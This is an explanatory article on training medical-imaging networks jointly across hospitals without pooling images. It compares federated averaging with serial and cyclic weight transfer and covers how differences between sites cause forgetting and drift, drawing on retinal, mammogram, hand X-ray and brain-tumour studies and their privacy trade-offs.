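# Data differences between hospitals and forgetting in jointly trained medical-imaging models

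## How hospitals train one model without pooling their images

Most programs that read medical images, for instance to outline a tumour on a brain scan or flag tuberculosis on a chest X-ray, are now neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. To train the network, a computer runs labelled images through it, scores the errors with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update of the weights is a step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through a set of images.

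A network trained on few images, or on images from one scanner, tends to do badly on other patients. A single hospital seldom has enough images, particularly of rare diseases, and hospitals rarely share them. Researchers have therefore tried having each participating hospital, or site, train the same network on its own images and pass on only the weights. The resulting shared model often performs nearly as well as one trained on all the images in one place. But sites differ in their patients, scanners and diagnoses, so the shared model can forget at one site what it learned at another, or do well on average but badly at a particular site.

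### Why the images stay where they are

Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, gave three reasons why hospitals might not pool their images. High-resolution images take up a lot of storage and are awkward to move, law or ethics may forbid sharing them, and hospitals may prefer to keep them because they are valuable. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning*, add that a hospital has no workable way to recall copies it has shared, which is a practical problem for consent.

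Removing patients' names from medical images does not fully protect their privacy. Anyone with a three-dimensional CT or MRI scan of a head can reconstruct the face from it. Chest X-rays can also identify patients, although they look anonymous to most people. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification...* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, the network scored the matching pair higher 99.4% of the time, and it still recognised 86% of matches when the two X-rays were taken twelve years apart. It relied mostly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, which cannot be removed without spoiling the image. An attacker who has one named X-ray of a patient can therefore find the same patient in a supposedly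 anonymous collection and read off the diagnoses.

The US health department, HHS, lets hospitals share health data freely once an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small, or once the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including biometric identifiers and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". HHS concedes that a small risk remains either way. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* page outlines a regulation, in force since March 2025, that may loosen European law somewhat. It will let researchers request anonymised health data, though any patient may object without giving a reason. Under the regulation's Article 105, the rules on these requests apply from 26 March 2029, and later for some kinds of data.

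Keeping the images at each hospital does not guarantee privacy. In a briefing on this kind of training, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions against treating the exchanged weights as anonymous, because an attacker may be able to infer from them whether a given person's data was used.

### Pooled, parallel and serial training

Pooled training is the usual method and the usual baseline for comparison. All hospitals copy their images to one place, and one network trains on the combined set. A training step may use images from several hospitals, and the network trains on every hospital's images again in each epoch.

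Parallel training, better known as federated learning, keeps the images apart. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for mobile phones. With hospitals it runs like this:

1. A server sends the current shared model to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own images for a fixed number of steps or epochs.
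3. Each site sends its new weights back. The images stay.
4. The server combines the copies into a new shared model.
5. The server sends that model out, and the cycle repeats until performance is good enough or a preset limit is reached.

One such cycle is a round. The standard way of combining the copies is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ(t+1) is the set of weights that site k returns in round t+1, nₖ is the number of images at site k, and n is the total across sites. The sum is a weighted average, which the server computes separately for each weight in the network. If a hospital has 40% of the images, its weights are multiplied by 0.4.

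If every site takes exactly one step, using all its images at once, FedAvg gives the same result as one step of pooled training. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting sites take many steps between exchanges. They also tested whether averaging the weights of two separately trained networks gives a usable model, using networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks had started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. When they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins with all sites holding the same model.

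The formula has many variants, but in *Federated Learning*, a review of 154 research papers on medical images, Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025) found that plain FedAvg was still commonly used for every image type and task they examined.

In serial training, the model travels from site to site, and each site continues training from the weights it receives, with no averaging. Chang and colleagues distinguished two forms. In the single-pass form, the first site trains the model until its results on validation images stop improving, then passes it on, and each site trains it only once. In the cyclic form, each site trains the model for a small fixed number of epochs before passing it on, and the model goes round the sites many times. Chang and colleagues call serial training "weight transfer", while *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (Sheller, Reina and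 colleagues, 2018) uses the term "institutional incremental learning".

Serial training is appealing when only a few hospitals take part. Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning*, argue that a coordinating server is expensive and makes most sense for millions of weak devices such as phones, whereas hospitals are few and have their own computers. The hospitals still need a way to pass the model between them. *Distributed deep learning for robust multi-site segmentation of CT imaging* (2019) describes cyclic training between the US National Institutes of Health and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Both connected to a third machine that held the weights in a single folder, and identical scripts at each site loaded the model, trained it and saved it back. The third machine did no averaging, and neither institution shared its images with the other.

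The main setting to choose is how much each hospital trains locally between exchanges. *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images*, for example, capped parallel training at 100 epochs in total, split into 100, 50 or 25 rounds. More exchanges require more network traffic and coordination. Fewer exchanges let each site train longer and fit the model more closely to its own data, which matters only because the sites' data differ.

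### How the data differ between sites

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each sample is drawn independently from the same source. If a researcher shuffles a large set of X-rays and divides it among four simulated hospitals, the four sets are IID. Data from real hospitals are non-IID, which McMahan and colleagues define to mean that the loss at one site may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all sites' data.

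Hospitals' data differ in several ways. Label skew means that diagnoses are more common at some sites than at others. A chest clinic may see tuberculosis on one X-ray in three and a screening programme on one in several hundred. Acquisition skew means that sites make their images differently. The eye photographs that Chang and colleagues used came from many camera models and ranged from 433 × 289 to 5184 × 3456 pixels, so clinics at opposite ends of that range would train on very different pictures of the same disease. Quantity skew means that some sites have more images than others. In Sheller and colleagues' brain-scan study, the ten hospitals had 70, 27, 17, 12, 11, 9, 6, 6, 4 and 3 patients for training. FedAvg would give the largest hospital 42% of the weight in the average and the smallest just under 2%.

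Real hospitals tend to differ in several of these ways at once. *Multicenter Privacy-Preserving Model Training for Deep Learning Brain Metastases Autosegmentation* (2024) covers hospitals that differed in how many metastases (secondary tumours) their patients had, where in the brain these lay, and scan resolution. Models trained and tested at a single hospital ranged from 0.625 to 0.876 on the F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of detections that are correct. Readers at two hospitals may also label the same image differently, a difference outside the three skews. Sheller and colleagues therefore want collaborating hospitals to agree on a documented labelling protocol.

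### Two separate harms

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, trace it to the type of scan, settings such as the magnetic field strength of an MRI machine, the patients (children's scans look different from adults') and the passage of time. Their formal definition covers only cases where the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Even a model trained on pooled images from ten hospitals may fail at an eleventh. Researchers test for this with a held-out site, a hospital whose images were not used in training.

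Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data, so it affects hospitals that took part in the training. Lowering the loss on hospital B's images changes weights that the network had tuned to hospital A's, and B's loss doesn't measure how much worse the model gets on A's images. Researchers can detect forgetting by scoring the model on A's images before and after it trains at B, which is how Sheller and colleagues found it among their ten hospitals.

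In the brain metastases study, researchers took a model from University Hospital Erlangen and trained it further in Zurich without any safeguard against forgetting. It scored 0.570 on the two hospitals' combined test images, below the 0.688 of single-site training, so adding the second hospital did net harm. When they added a loss term that kept the model's outputs close to its earlier ones, the score rose to 0.839. The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix some old images in with the new. Huang and colleagues point out that hospitals that do not share images cannot do this, though in cyclic training the model can at least return to the old images.

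Parallel training has a related problem called client drift. During local training, each site's copy of the model moves towards what works best for that site, and the average of the copies can differ from the best shared model. Researchers have proposed many methods to reduce this drift, such as penalizing copies for moving far from the shared model.

### A two-site example

Both effects show up in a network with a single weight, w. Suppose site A's loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and site B's is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. The two sites have the same number of images. Site B's curve is four times as steep, so moving w the same distance from the site's minimum raises the loss four times as much.

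For losses of this shape, *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) gives the best shared value as the average of the sites' own optima, weighted by the curvature of each site's loss. Here that is (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) / (1 + 4) = 8, which is where pooled training ends. Neither site is at its own optimum there, with a loss of 32 at A and 8 at B, but no other value gives a smaller total.

Each step subtracts from w the learning rate times the slope of the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step at site A multiplies w by 0.9, and a step at site B multiplies the distance between w and 10 by 0.6. Everything in the table comes from repeating these two steps until the result stops changing.

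| Training scheme | Final w | Loss at A | Loss at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| Single-pass to convergence, B last | 10.00 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Single-pass to convergence, A last | 0.00 | 0.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Cyclic, 1 step per visit, after A's turn | 7.83 | 30.6 | 9.5 | 40.1 |
| Cyclic, 1 step per visit, after B's turn | 8.70 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 41.2 |
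| Cyclic, 5 steps per visit, after A's turn | 5.71 | 16.3 | 36.8 | 53.1 |
| Cyclic, 5 steps per visit, after B's turn | 9.67 | 46.7 | 0.2 | 46.9 |
| FedAvg, 1 local step | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| FedAvg, 5 local steps | 6.93 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| FedAvg, both sites train to convergence | 5.00 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

When a model makes a single pass through the sites and trains to convergence at each, it forgets what it learned at the first site and ends up effectively the same as a model trained only at the last. The order of the sites also matters, with far worse overall results when training ends at A than when it ends at B.

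In cyclic training, the model keeps oscillating indefinitely, so the version a hospital gets depends on when training stops. With five steps per visit, hospital A's loss is 16.3 when the model leaves A and 46.7 when it returns. With one step per visit, the oscillation is much smaller.

FedAvg converges, but with more than one local step per round it converges to the wrong value. Suppose both sites start at the correct answer, 8. After one step, A's copy is at 7.2 and B's is at 8.8, so the average is still 8. After five steps, A's copy has fallen by 3.28 to 4.72, but B's has risen by only 1.84 to 9.84 because it has nearly reached B's optimum of 10. The average is now 7.28, and further rounds lower it to 6.93. The site with the flatter loss, A, has too much influence. If both sites train to convergence in each round, the steepness of their losses no longer affects the result, and the server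 averages 0 and 10 to get 5.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, showed that for losses of this shape the worst possible error is a fixed multiple of the sites' disagreement, measured by how steeply their losses slope at the best shared value. When the curvatures lie between 1 and 4 and each site trains to convergence, the multiple is 3/8. In the example, the slopes at w = 8 are +8 and −8, so the disagreement is 8 and the worst possible error is 3. The example reaches this maximum, since the distance from 8 to 5 is 3.

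Sites may still want to take several local steps because the model improves faster at first. Starting from w = 0, FedAvg reaches 6.10 after five rounds with one local step per round and 6.90 with five. The one-step version is closer to 8 only from the seventh round on. If communication is the main constraint and the model need not be perfect, five steps may be the better choice. A smaller learning rate also helps. According to *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021), the error in such problems grows in proportion to the learning rate and to the number of local steps beyond the first. At a rate of 0.01, FedAvg with five steps settles at 7.90 and the cyclic swing narrows to between 7.82 and 8.22, but training is slower.

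Passing the model from site to site (serial training) can work better than averaging (parallel training), although averaging does better in the table. In *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu (2023) proved a better guarantee per round for serial training when sites differ, and serial training did better in their experiments when the sites were extremely different. Their proof assumes that the order of the sites is reshuffled every round and that the learning rate is small. For the two sites here, with five steps per visit, the learning rate limit is about 0.004, far below the 0.1 in the table. Their experiments also simulated large numbers of small devices rather than hospitals. Their comparisons are per round, and a serial round takes longer because the sites work one after another.

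Unequal numbers of images change the target of training. If site A had nine times as many images as site B, the best shared value would be 3.08 instead of 8, and B's loss there would be about 96. B's loss is high because B has only a tenth of the weight in the average the sites agreed to minimise. Pooled training would give the same value, so the loss is not due to forgetting or drift. Rieke and colleagues advise participants to agree before training on what "best model" means, since the best model overall may not be the best for a given hospital.

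The example's main limitation is that it has only one weight, so whatever suits A must hurt B. Real networks have millions of weights and may be able to fit both sites at once. If the toy network instead has two weights, u and v, with loss u²/2 at A and 2(v − 10)² at B, training at B leaves u unchanged, and a single pass in either order ends at u = 0 and v = 10 with no loss at either site. This is consistent with Wang's bound, in which the disagreement and the error are both zero if one model suits every site perfectly, however long the sites train between rounds. Hospitals presumably fall between these two examples, since a tumour looks broadly alike on any scanner.

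Other simplifications make the methods look better than they would in practice. Real sites take far more than five steps at a time. A hospital with 1,500 images, training in batches of 32, takes about 47 in a single epoch. Smaller hospitals take fewer, and *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* proves that unequal numbers of steps produce a lasting error of their own. Real steps are also noisy, because each uses a random batch of images. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) shows that for losses with a less simple shape, this noise biases FedAvg even when all sites have identical data. Every number in the table is a loss on the sites' own training data, so none measures how the model would do on new patients, at these two hospitals or at a third.

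## Retinal photographs: passing a model between simulated hospitals

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from photographs. In *Distributed deep learning networks among institutions for medical imaging* (2018), Chang and colleagues compared serial training with pooled training using a public collection of 35,126 such photographs from 17,563 patients. Four slices of the collection stood in for hospitals.

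### Four hospitals from one shuffled collection

A clinician had graded every photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Chang and colleagues counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, and excluded grade 1 because it fell between the two. They used only left eyes, because a patient's two eyes tend to be in a similar condition. They randomly assigned patients to four simulated institutions of 1,500 each, a validation set of 3,000 and a test set of 3,000. Every group was half healthy and half diseased, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

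Accuracy levels off as a training set grows, and Chang and colleagues chose the figure of 1,500 so that each site would be too small to reach that level alone. The large benefit of joint training is therefore partly a result of this choice, and a hospital with a very big archive would presumably gain less.

Each site trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier. Chang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on mammograms from 800 patients with a breast mass, using a similar network to classify each mass as benign or malignant, and on everyday photographs in 20 categories from the ImageNet collection. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test images. The single-site row is the mean of four models, and each cyclic row is the mean of three runs.

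| Training scheme | Retinal photographs | Mammograms | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 56.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| Average of the four sites' outputs | 60.0 | 61.1 | 38.6 |
| Single-pass | 68.1 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Cyclic, 20 epochs per visit | 76.1 | 65.4 | 46.6 |
| Cyclic, 1 epoch per visit | 77.3 | 69.1 | 49.3 |
| Pooled | 78.7 | 70.7 | 48.9 |

Averaging outputs means running all four finished models on each photograph and averaging their probabilities. On the retinal photographs, this barely beat the best single site, which scored 59.0%. Averaging can cancel some of the models' errors, but it can't make up for what each model failed to learn from too few images.

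The single pass did better on the retinal photographs and no better on the other two collections. But it correctly classified only 70.4% of the 6,000 retinal photographs it had trained on, against 89.4% for pooled training. Cyclic training with one epoch per visit also reached 89.4%, because the model could return to every site many times.

On the retinal photographs, the remaining gap of 1.4 percentage points between cyclic and pooled training is hard to distinguish from noise. With 3,000 test images, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, and Chang and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for pooled training. On the everyday photographs, cyclic training did slightly better than pooled training.

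Shorter visits helped slightly. On the retinal photographs, visits of 20, 10 and 5 epochs gave 76.1%, 75.9% and 76.1%, while visits of 4, 2 and 1 epochs gave 77.4%, 77.8% and 77.3%. The other two collections showed the same tendency. *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images* reported a similar result on real scans from several institutions and scanner makers, where two epochs per visit worked best for finding aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and one for finding brain metastases. Chang and colleagues thought that hospitals burdened by frequent transfers could use longer visits and lose little performance.

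### Twenty hospitals that could learn nothing alone

Chang and colleagues then divided 6,000 patients into 20 sites of 300 each. A network trained at one site had an accuracy of 49.8%, about chance. They ran cyclic training with one epoch per visit. Accuracy rose as they added sites, and with all 20 it reached 78.7%, the same as pooled training.

The study's most striking result is that a hospital whose own model is useless can still contribute to a good one. This matters most for rare diseases, where every hospital may be in the position of those 300-patient sites. Twenty real clinics with 300 patients each might not do as well, because of how Chang and colleagues made their simulated sites.

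The original photographs varied widely, but shuffling gave each simulated hospital about the same mixture of cameras, number of patients and share of disease. This removed acquisition skew, quantity skew and label skew, leaving only chance variation between random samples from one source, the mildest difference that separate sites can have. The single pass still scored about ten points lower than pooled training.

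Chang and colleagues acknowledged these limits and left unequal sites to later work. Cyclic training has since become a standard option. NVIDIA's *Hello Cyclic Weight Transfer*, a tutorial for its federated learning software, presents the method as an alternative to FedAvg and demonstrates it on handwritten digits. But *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* still lists the method's inability to handle differences in sites' data or labels as its notable weakness.

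### Correcting for unequal numbers and unequal diagnoses

Several members of the same group took up the problem two years later. In *Accounting for data variability in multi-institutional distributed deep learning for medical imaging*, Balachandar, Chang and colleagues (2020) again split retinal photographs and chest X-rays among simulated hospitals, but this time made the hospitals unequal in size or mix of diagnoses. They then changed the cyclic procedure to compensate for these differences.

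The remedy for quantity skew was to make the number of training steps at each site proportional to its number of images. If one site has 300 images, another has 3,000, and both train for 50 steps per visit with batches of 32, the small site goes through each of its images more than five times, while the large one gets through about half of its own. A photograph from the small site then has ten times the influence of one from the large site, and the network may start to memorise it. Proportional training gives the small site 9 steps and the large one 93, about one epoch each. In the most unequal split of the retinal photographs, this brought cyclic training to 98.6% of the accuracy of pooled training. As in pooled training, each image then has about the same influence, so a small hospital's patients have little influence overall.

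Balachandar and colleagues tried two corrections for label skew. Without correction, a network training at a site with 1,350 healthy and 150 diseased patients can do well by predicting "healthy" nearly every time, and it will carry that bias to the next site.

- **Locally weighted minibatch sampling** changes which images enter each batch. To fill a batch half with diseased patients, this site has to draw each diseased image nine times as often as each healthy one.
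- **Cyclically weighted loss** leaves the batches alone and changes the penalty for errors. At this site a mistake on a diseased patient would cost nine times as much as one on a healthy patient. The weights change as the model moves round, since each site has its own mix.

On average, weighted sampling and a weighted loss push the network's weights in the same direction. But weighted sampling repeatedly shows the network the same 150 photographs, while a weighted loss produces occasional large steps when a rare case appears. Their results were also close. In the retinal split with the greatest label skew, weighted sampling reached 98.6% of pooled accuracy and the weighted loss 99.1%.

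These percentages are relative to the score from pooled training. If that score was 78.7%, as in the earlier study, then 98.6% of it would be 77.6% and 99.1% would be 78.0%, a loss of about one percentage point.

Balachandar and colleagues also used a cyclical learning rate, which rises and falls repeatedly during training, whereas the usual schedule only lowers the rate. Their changes brought cyclic training significantly closer to pooled training.

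None of this addresses acquisition skew, and Balachandar and colleagues left other sources of variation for later research. Reweighting also cannot help a site with no diseased patients, because there are no diseased cases to weight.

### Forgetting under strong label skew

In *Handling Data Heterogeneity with Generative Replay in Collaborative Learning for Medical Imaging*, Qu, Balachandar and colleagues (2021) tested stronger label skew. They again divided 6,000 retinal photographs among four simulated sites, this time in three ways: with identical mixes of healthy and diseased eyes at each site, with a mild skew, and with a strong skew.

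Qu and colleagues measured the skew as the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over every pair of sites. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With only two labels, it equals the difference between two sites' shares of diseased patients, so a site with 90% diseased and a site with 30% would score 0.6. The mean is zero when all sites have the same mix. Two sites with no label in common score 1, but the mean over four sites with two labels cannot exceed two thirds, because some pairs must have similar mixes.

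To show forgetting, they trained a model in cyclic order on the strongly skewed split and, after each visit to a site, tested it on the training images from all four sites. They used the proportional steps from the 2020 study, so unequal site sizes should not explain the result. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the four rows above it.

| Accuracy (%) on images from | After site 1 | After site 2 | After site 3 | After site 4 |
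|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 95.6 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 |
| Site 2 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| Site 3 | 23.4 | 53.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Site 4 | 9.4 | 41.8 | 95.7 | 97.7 |
| Mean | 53.0 | 68.6 | 81.9 | 75.1 |

After training at site 1, the model classified only 9.4% of site 4's photographs correctly, far worse than guessing. A network trained mostly on one diagnosis learns to favour it, and that diagnosis is nearly always wrong where the mix is reversed. By the end of the cycle, the model's accuracy at site 1 had fallen from 95.6% to 51.7%. Sites 1 and 2 evidently resembled each other, as did sites 3 and 4, so most of the loss in accuracy came when the model moved from one pair to the other. Mean accuracy was higher after site 3 than after site 4, so the last model in the cycle was not the best one.

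### Replaying other hospitals' images

The sites could not train on one another's real images, so Qu and colleagues gave each site artificial images instead, a method they call generative replay. They used a network called VQ-VAE-2 as the generator. Its encoder compresses an image into two small grids of codes, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from those codes.

In the version they call CWT+Replay (CWT stands for cyclic weight transfer), training runs as follows:

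1. The generator trains at one site until it stops improving, then moves to the next. There it trains on that site's real images mixed with images it rebuilds from earlier sites, so that it does not forget them either.
2. The sites send the codes for their images to a server, together with the diagnoses.
3. The server sends the decoder, all the codes and all the diagnoses to every site.
4. The classifier then goes round the sites as in ordinary cyclic training, but at each one it trains on the local photographs and the rebuilt ones together.

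Every site now trains on data close to that of the whole population, so the classifier should forget much less. The same generator can also supply data for FedAvg.

Qu and colleagues' other version, FedReplay, skips rebuilding images. One site trains a ResNet-34 on its own photographs, and the network's first layers become an encoder that all sites share. Each site runs its images through the encoder and sends the outputs and diagnoses to a server once. The server trains the rest of the network on everything it receives. Because most of the training happens on the server, no model passes between sites and forgets what it learned earlier, and no local copies drift apart.

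On the evenly mixed split, all the methods came close to pooled training. As the skew grew, ordinary cyclic training and FedAvg fell well behind. On the strongly skewed retinal photographs, Qu and colleagues report that their method's accuracy was about 4.9% better than the best competing method's.

The contrast was larger on a second task, estimating a child's age in months from a hand X-ray. A class-weighted loss cannot be used for this task because the answer is a number, so there are no classes to weight. The table gives the average error in months, so lower is better.

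| Method | Identical mixes | Strong skew |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 6.88 | 27.88 |
| FedAvg | 7.26 | 30.87 |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 7.49 | 21.81 |
| FedAvg with 5% of the data shared | 7.99 | 15.63 |
| CWT+Replay | 7.60 | 7.84 |
| CWT+Replay with privacy noise | 7.89 | 9.84 |

With server momentum, the server carries part of earlier rounds' changes into each new average, which smooths out swings. Sharing 5% of the data requires hospitals to release some real images, which is what they set out to avoid. Under strong skew, CWT+Replay had half the error of even that method and did hardly worse than it had with identical mixes. When the sites were alike, replay did slightly worse than plain cyclic training, so it is worth using only if the sites differ.

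### What the generator may leak

Qu and colleagues concede that replayed images may reveal patients' private information, and give this as one reason for developing FedReplay. In CWT+Replay, they sent the codes of the real photographs to get better images, so each rebuilt image corresponds to an actual patient rather than an invented eye. Every participating hospital receives what it needs to rebuild all of these images, along with their diagnoses. This is closer to exchanging compressed photographs than a model, which may be a large part of why the method works so well. Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised patients from the shape of their lungs and ribs, and a rebuilt image that is good enough to train on could well preserve such identifying features.

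Qu and colleagues mention the alternative of training another network to produce new codes and sending that network instead. The images would then no longer match patients one to one, but their quality might drop, and the network could still reproduce some of its training examples.

Their main safeguard was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one patient's data can change the result of a computation. While training the generator, they capped each image's influence on each step and added random noise. Under this limit, including a patient can make any given outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small extra probability δ. For the hand X-rays, with 1,144 images per site, they obtained ε = 17.8 and δ = 1/1,144. This is a very weak limit, since e^17.8 is about 54 million and even a procedure that published one patient's image at random would satisfy that δ. Protection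 can be stronger at larger sites, so small hospitals, which have the most to gain from joint training, get the weakest protection. Qu and colleagues calculate that 10,000 images allow 300 epochs of training at an ε of 5 or less, where the factor is at most about 148.

The noise is also added only to the generator's weights. The codes come directly from individual patients' images and are sent without noise, so even a small ε would not protect them.

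FedReplay avoids rebuilding images, and Qu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot recover the originals as long as the encoder stays secret. That assumption is weak because every participating site holds the encoder, and so must any hospital that later uses the finished model on its own patients. The encoder is also shallow, with one convolutional layer and two simple operations. In a standard ResNet-34, that layer turns a 256 × 256 colour image into 64 maps of 128 × 128 values, about five times as many numbers as the image contained. That output is large enough to preserve the original image, and the server stores it for every patient.

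## Brain tumour scans: forgetting among ten real hospitals

The retinal studies created their hospitals by dividing up one collection. In 2018, Sheller and colleagues used the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) collection, a public set of brain MRI scans from several hospitals. They gave each of ten sites the patients from one real hospital, so the sites kept the real differences between hospitals. The largest site had 70 of the 165 training patients and the smallest had 3.

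All the patients had high-grade glioma, a fast-growing brain tumour. Experts had marked three areas on each scan: the swollen or invaded tissue around the tumour, the solid or dead core, and the part that takes up contrast dye. Sheller and colleagues merged these into one whole-tumour region. They trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in images, to find that region on one type of MRI scan.

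They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient. If P is the set of pixels the network marks and T is the set inside the experts' outline, then

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

Two outlines of 1,000 pixels each that share 850 pixels have a Dice score of 0.85. Expert neuroradiologists' outlines of whole tumours agree with one another at about that level, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A network that reaches 0.86 is therefore about as close to the reference as a second expert would be.

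### Pooled, parallel and serial training compared

Sheller and colleagues also shuffled the patients and divided them evenly among 4, 8, 16 or 32 simulated sites. The table gives the Dice score on validation patients. Each site trained for one epoch per round in parallel training and one epoch per visit in cyclic training.

| Training scheme | Ten real hospitals | 4 sites | 8 sites | 16 sites | 32 sites |
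|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Cyclic | 0.82 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.82 | 0.809 |
| Single-pass | 0.803 | 0.841 | 0.823 | 0.82 | 0.701 |

Pooled training scored 0.862, which was 0.01 higher than parallel training at the real hospitals. This gap probably overstates how much the score drops when the scans are kept apart, because the pooled score is the best of several runs and the parallel score is an average. The pooled model also trained on 178 patients, compared with 165 across the ten hospitals, because Sheller and colleagues set aside more of the hospitals' patients for validation so that the smallest hospitals could contribute some.

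The cyclic score averages the model's scores after every cycle of every run. Its standard deviation was 0.04, against 0.002 for parallel training, and the best cyclic models did as well as the parallel ones. Hospitals using cyclic training could therefore end up with a model as good as FedAvg's or a clearly worse one, depending on when they stopped training.

### The first hospital's score

To look for forgetting, Sheller and colleagues tracked the model's Dice score on the first hospital's own training scans. In cyclic training, the score peaked right after that hospital's turn, fell while the other hospitals trained, and rose again when the model returned there. The score held steady in parallel training. Cyclic training thus produced the same oscillation as in the two-site example, here in a real network with real differences between hospitals.

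The curve covers training scans, so it measures how much the model retained about patients it had already seen. Sheller and colleagues described the loss as "some amount of" forgetting. They suspected that the forgetting caused the unstable validation scores but left the question to later work.

Forgetting was much milder here than in the strongly skewed retinal experiment, probably in part because the tasks differ. A retinal photograph has one label, so a site with few diseased patients has few diseased examples. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, point out that in segmentation a single image contains many positive and negative examples, because every pixel has a label. Even the hospital with three patients could provide many examples of both tumour and healthy tissue.

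### The same patients at more sites

The simulated splits separate the effect of small sites from that of real differences between hospitals. Shuffling removed any systematic difference between sites, but cyclic training still got worse as the number of sites grew. With 32 sites, each had fewer than six patients on average.

Chang and colleagues had found the opposite with retinal photographs, where cyclic training improved as more sites joined and matched pooled training at 20 sites. But each new site in their study added 300 patients. Sheller and colleagues divided a fixed total of 178 patients among more sites, so each site had less data.

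Single-pass training had the largest drop in score, to 0.701 with 32 sites. Each site trained until its own validation score had not improved for eight epochs, then passed on its best model. A site with so few patients presumably had only one or two for validation, too few to judge reliably when to stop, and a bad choice could not be corrected later because each site trained the model only once.

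Parallel training kept its quality but needed more rounds, for which Sheller and colleagues give two reasons. A site with few patients takes few steps per round, so the average moves only a little. Very small random samples also differ from one another, even when they come from the same source. By comparison, the pooled model reached a competitive score within three epochs and peaked at twelve.

### Which version to keep

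Networks do not improve steadily, so developers normally test the model on validation images throughout training and keep the version that scores best. Parallel training makes this easy even though the images stay at separate hospitals. Every hospital starts each round with the same shared model, so each can test it on its own validation patients and send a score to the server, which can combine the scores.

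In cyclic training, each hospital changes the model before passing it on, so the hospitals don't all hold the same version until training ends. Each hospital can test only the version it receives or the one it produces, and only on its own patients. Scores of 0.88 at hospital 3 and 0.81 at hospital 4 could mean that the model got worse or that hospital 4's tumours are harder to outline. Forgetting also biases the scores, because a hospital that tests the model just after training it does so when the model performs best on that hospital's patients.

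Sheller and colleagues conclude that cyclic training needs a full validation after every cycle. This requires sending the same version of the model to every hospital once more per cycle and combining the results. With these added steps, they say, cyclic training is arguably more complex than parallel training and uses more communication, which removes its main attraction. Chang and colleagues did not have this problem because they used a common validation set, which real hospitals could assemble only by pooling images.

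### Parallel training at unusual hospitals

Parallel training did not cause forgetting at the first hospital, but the average score can be good even when results at other hospitals are poor. Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2024) examined this in *Federated brain tumor segmentation*, using a later BraTS release of around 1,200 scans from 23 institutions, several of which had ten patients or fewer. They scored the whole tumour, the tumour core and the dye-absorbing part separately and averaged the three. The average was 0.903 for pooled training, 0.891 for FedAvg and 0.871 for a model trained only at institution 1, one of the two largest.

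The loss varied between hospitals. FedAvg did significantly worse than pooled training at institutions 3, 12, 13, 14 and 15, which apparently had unusual patients. Pooled training also did worse at these five than elsewhere, so their scans were difficult for any shared model.

Manthe and colleagues then tried to help these hospitals in several ways:

- **Equal weights.** Giving every institution the same weight in the average narrowed the loss at institution 13 but slowed training, and the overall score fell to 0.871.
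- **Favouring the hospitals that do worst.** A method called q-FedAvg made scores more even across institutions, mostly by lowering the others. The overall score was 0.803.
- **Correcting drift.** SCAFFOLD estimates how each site's updates differ from the group's and adjusts for the difference during local training. It scored 0.897 and recovered much of the loss at the five institutions, but doubled the network traffic.
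- **Separate models by tumour grade.** Grouping institutions by whether their tumours were high-grade or low-grade, and continuing training within each group, gave 0.896. Institutions 12 to 15 gained significantly, so tumour grade was probably much of what made them unusual. Hospitals would have to disclose what kinds of tumour they treat.

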